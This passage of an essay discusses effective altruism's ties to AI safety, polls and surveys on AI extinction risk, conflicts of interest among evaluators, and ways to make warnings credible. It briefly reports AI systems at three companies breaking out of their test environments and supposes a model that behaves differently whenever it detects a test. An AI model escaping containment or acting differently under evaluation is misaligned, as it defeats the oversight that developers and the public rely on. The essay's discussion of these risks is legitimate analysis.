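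Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, makes the same point about closeness through satire. Greenwood imagines an America that left drone safety to young graduates who feared that superintelligent dogs would grow thumbs and fly drones at people. These experts live in the same group houses as the drone companies' staff and go to the same parties, while real drones keep hitting passenger jets. The comparison assumes that the danger from AI is silly, but that is disputed. By September, AI systems at three companies had broken out of their test environments. The shared houses are a problem either way, and if the danger is real, it matters even more that the people checking a company don't live with its employees.

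### What the public thinks

Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a recent Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini thinks hostility to AI has grown since the September campaign against the movement began. If Sacks were right that the movement had manufactured public fear, the campaign might have reduced it. But Forlini gives no sample size, and "moderate" is vague, since one person might use it for a 1% chance and another for 30%. Coxon's posts also appeared in the same month as the officials' attacks, so the poll can't separate the effects of the two.

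It also doesn't measure what people think of effective altruism, which most of them had probably never heard of before the summer. A voter can fear AI without having read Yudkowsky. The Inquirer attributes much of the hostility towards AI to concerns about data centres, electricity bills and jobs, subjects the movement has said fairly little about. This is the main problem with the idea of a manufactured panic.

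AI researchers are closer to the independent expert in the table. The best-known survey of them is now three years old. In late 2023, AI Impacts got replies from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, so Hubinger's 10%, which sounded so shocking in September, was a fairly ordinary answer. Most of those invited didn't reply, and AI Impacts has ties to effective altruism, so the figures may be too high. Even allowing generously for that, the worry can't be confined to a few hundred people in Berkeley.

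### Making the warnings easier to trust

Many people's first response to the bad publicity has been to drop the name. Amodei now distances himself from the movement, and many AI-safety researchers no longer call themselves effective altruists. Some of them have changed their minds, and others never liked the label. But people who drop the label keep the same friends, funders and reading list, and outsiders find these harder to see. Dropping it can also backfire. A $20,159 scholarship would have drawn little attention if Coxon's first post had mentioned it, but a week later it was the centre of an exposé. Robinson instead wants to explain the movement's ideas better. He told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that people are curious about the movement and that its ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them. His approach is more sensible, although explanation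 won't satisfy critics who understand the ideas and dislike them.

Recruiting from outside does more, provided that the recruits are free to disagree and the organisation listens to them. In the example, the believer's warning was nearly worthless because believers so often warned about safe systems. Suppose an organisation hires enough doubters that it warns about 30% of safe systems instead of 70%, but also about 80% of dangerous ones instead of 90%. An outsider who heard its warning would then raise their estimate from 10% to 23%, rather than to 12.5%.

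Manifund, a fundraising body within the movement, recently hired Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm and was convicted of fraud. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) mentions the uproar this caused and argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Robinson's answer is that global health has for many years received much more of the money than AI has. That is a good answer about the past, but Coefficient's spending on AI safety is rising so fast that it may not remain true for much longer.

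Disclosing funding takes little effort, and there is no good argument against it. The Huxiu translation of Duncan's essay calls for compulsory declarations of interest, because the people who evaluate AI models and the people who build them belong to one circle of forty or fifty acquaintances. An ordinary declaration covers grants and shares. In this community it would also have to cover spouses, housemates and recent exes, which most people would dislike and some would reasonably refuse. A simpler rule would keep anyone with such a tie off the evaluation, since declaring the tie doesn't remove the bias and leaves readers to work out how much to discount the results.

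Ordinary journals send a paper to strangers, who can judge the argument without knowing who wrote it. For the reasons Hobbhahn gave, this review is too slow for a warning about a model that goes on sale next week, but a researcher can publish the warning at once and send the paper to a journal the same day. However, reviewers mostly read the paper and seldom repeat the research.

Independent replication, which the essay also asks for, would help most. An AI company could give a team of known sceptics the same access to a model as its own safety staff, and agree in advance that they may publish whatever they find. If people who expected nothing saw the model behave differently whenever it detected a test, their report would be stronger evidence than many more signatures from people who had expected it. If they saw no such change, those who believe the warnings would have to explain why.
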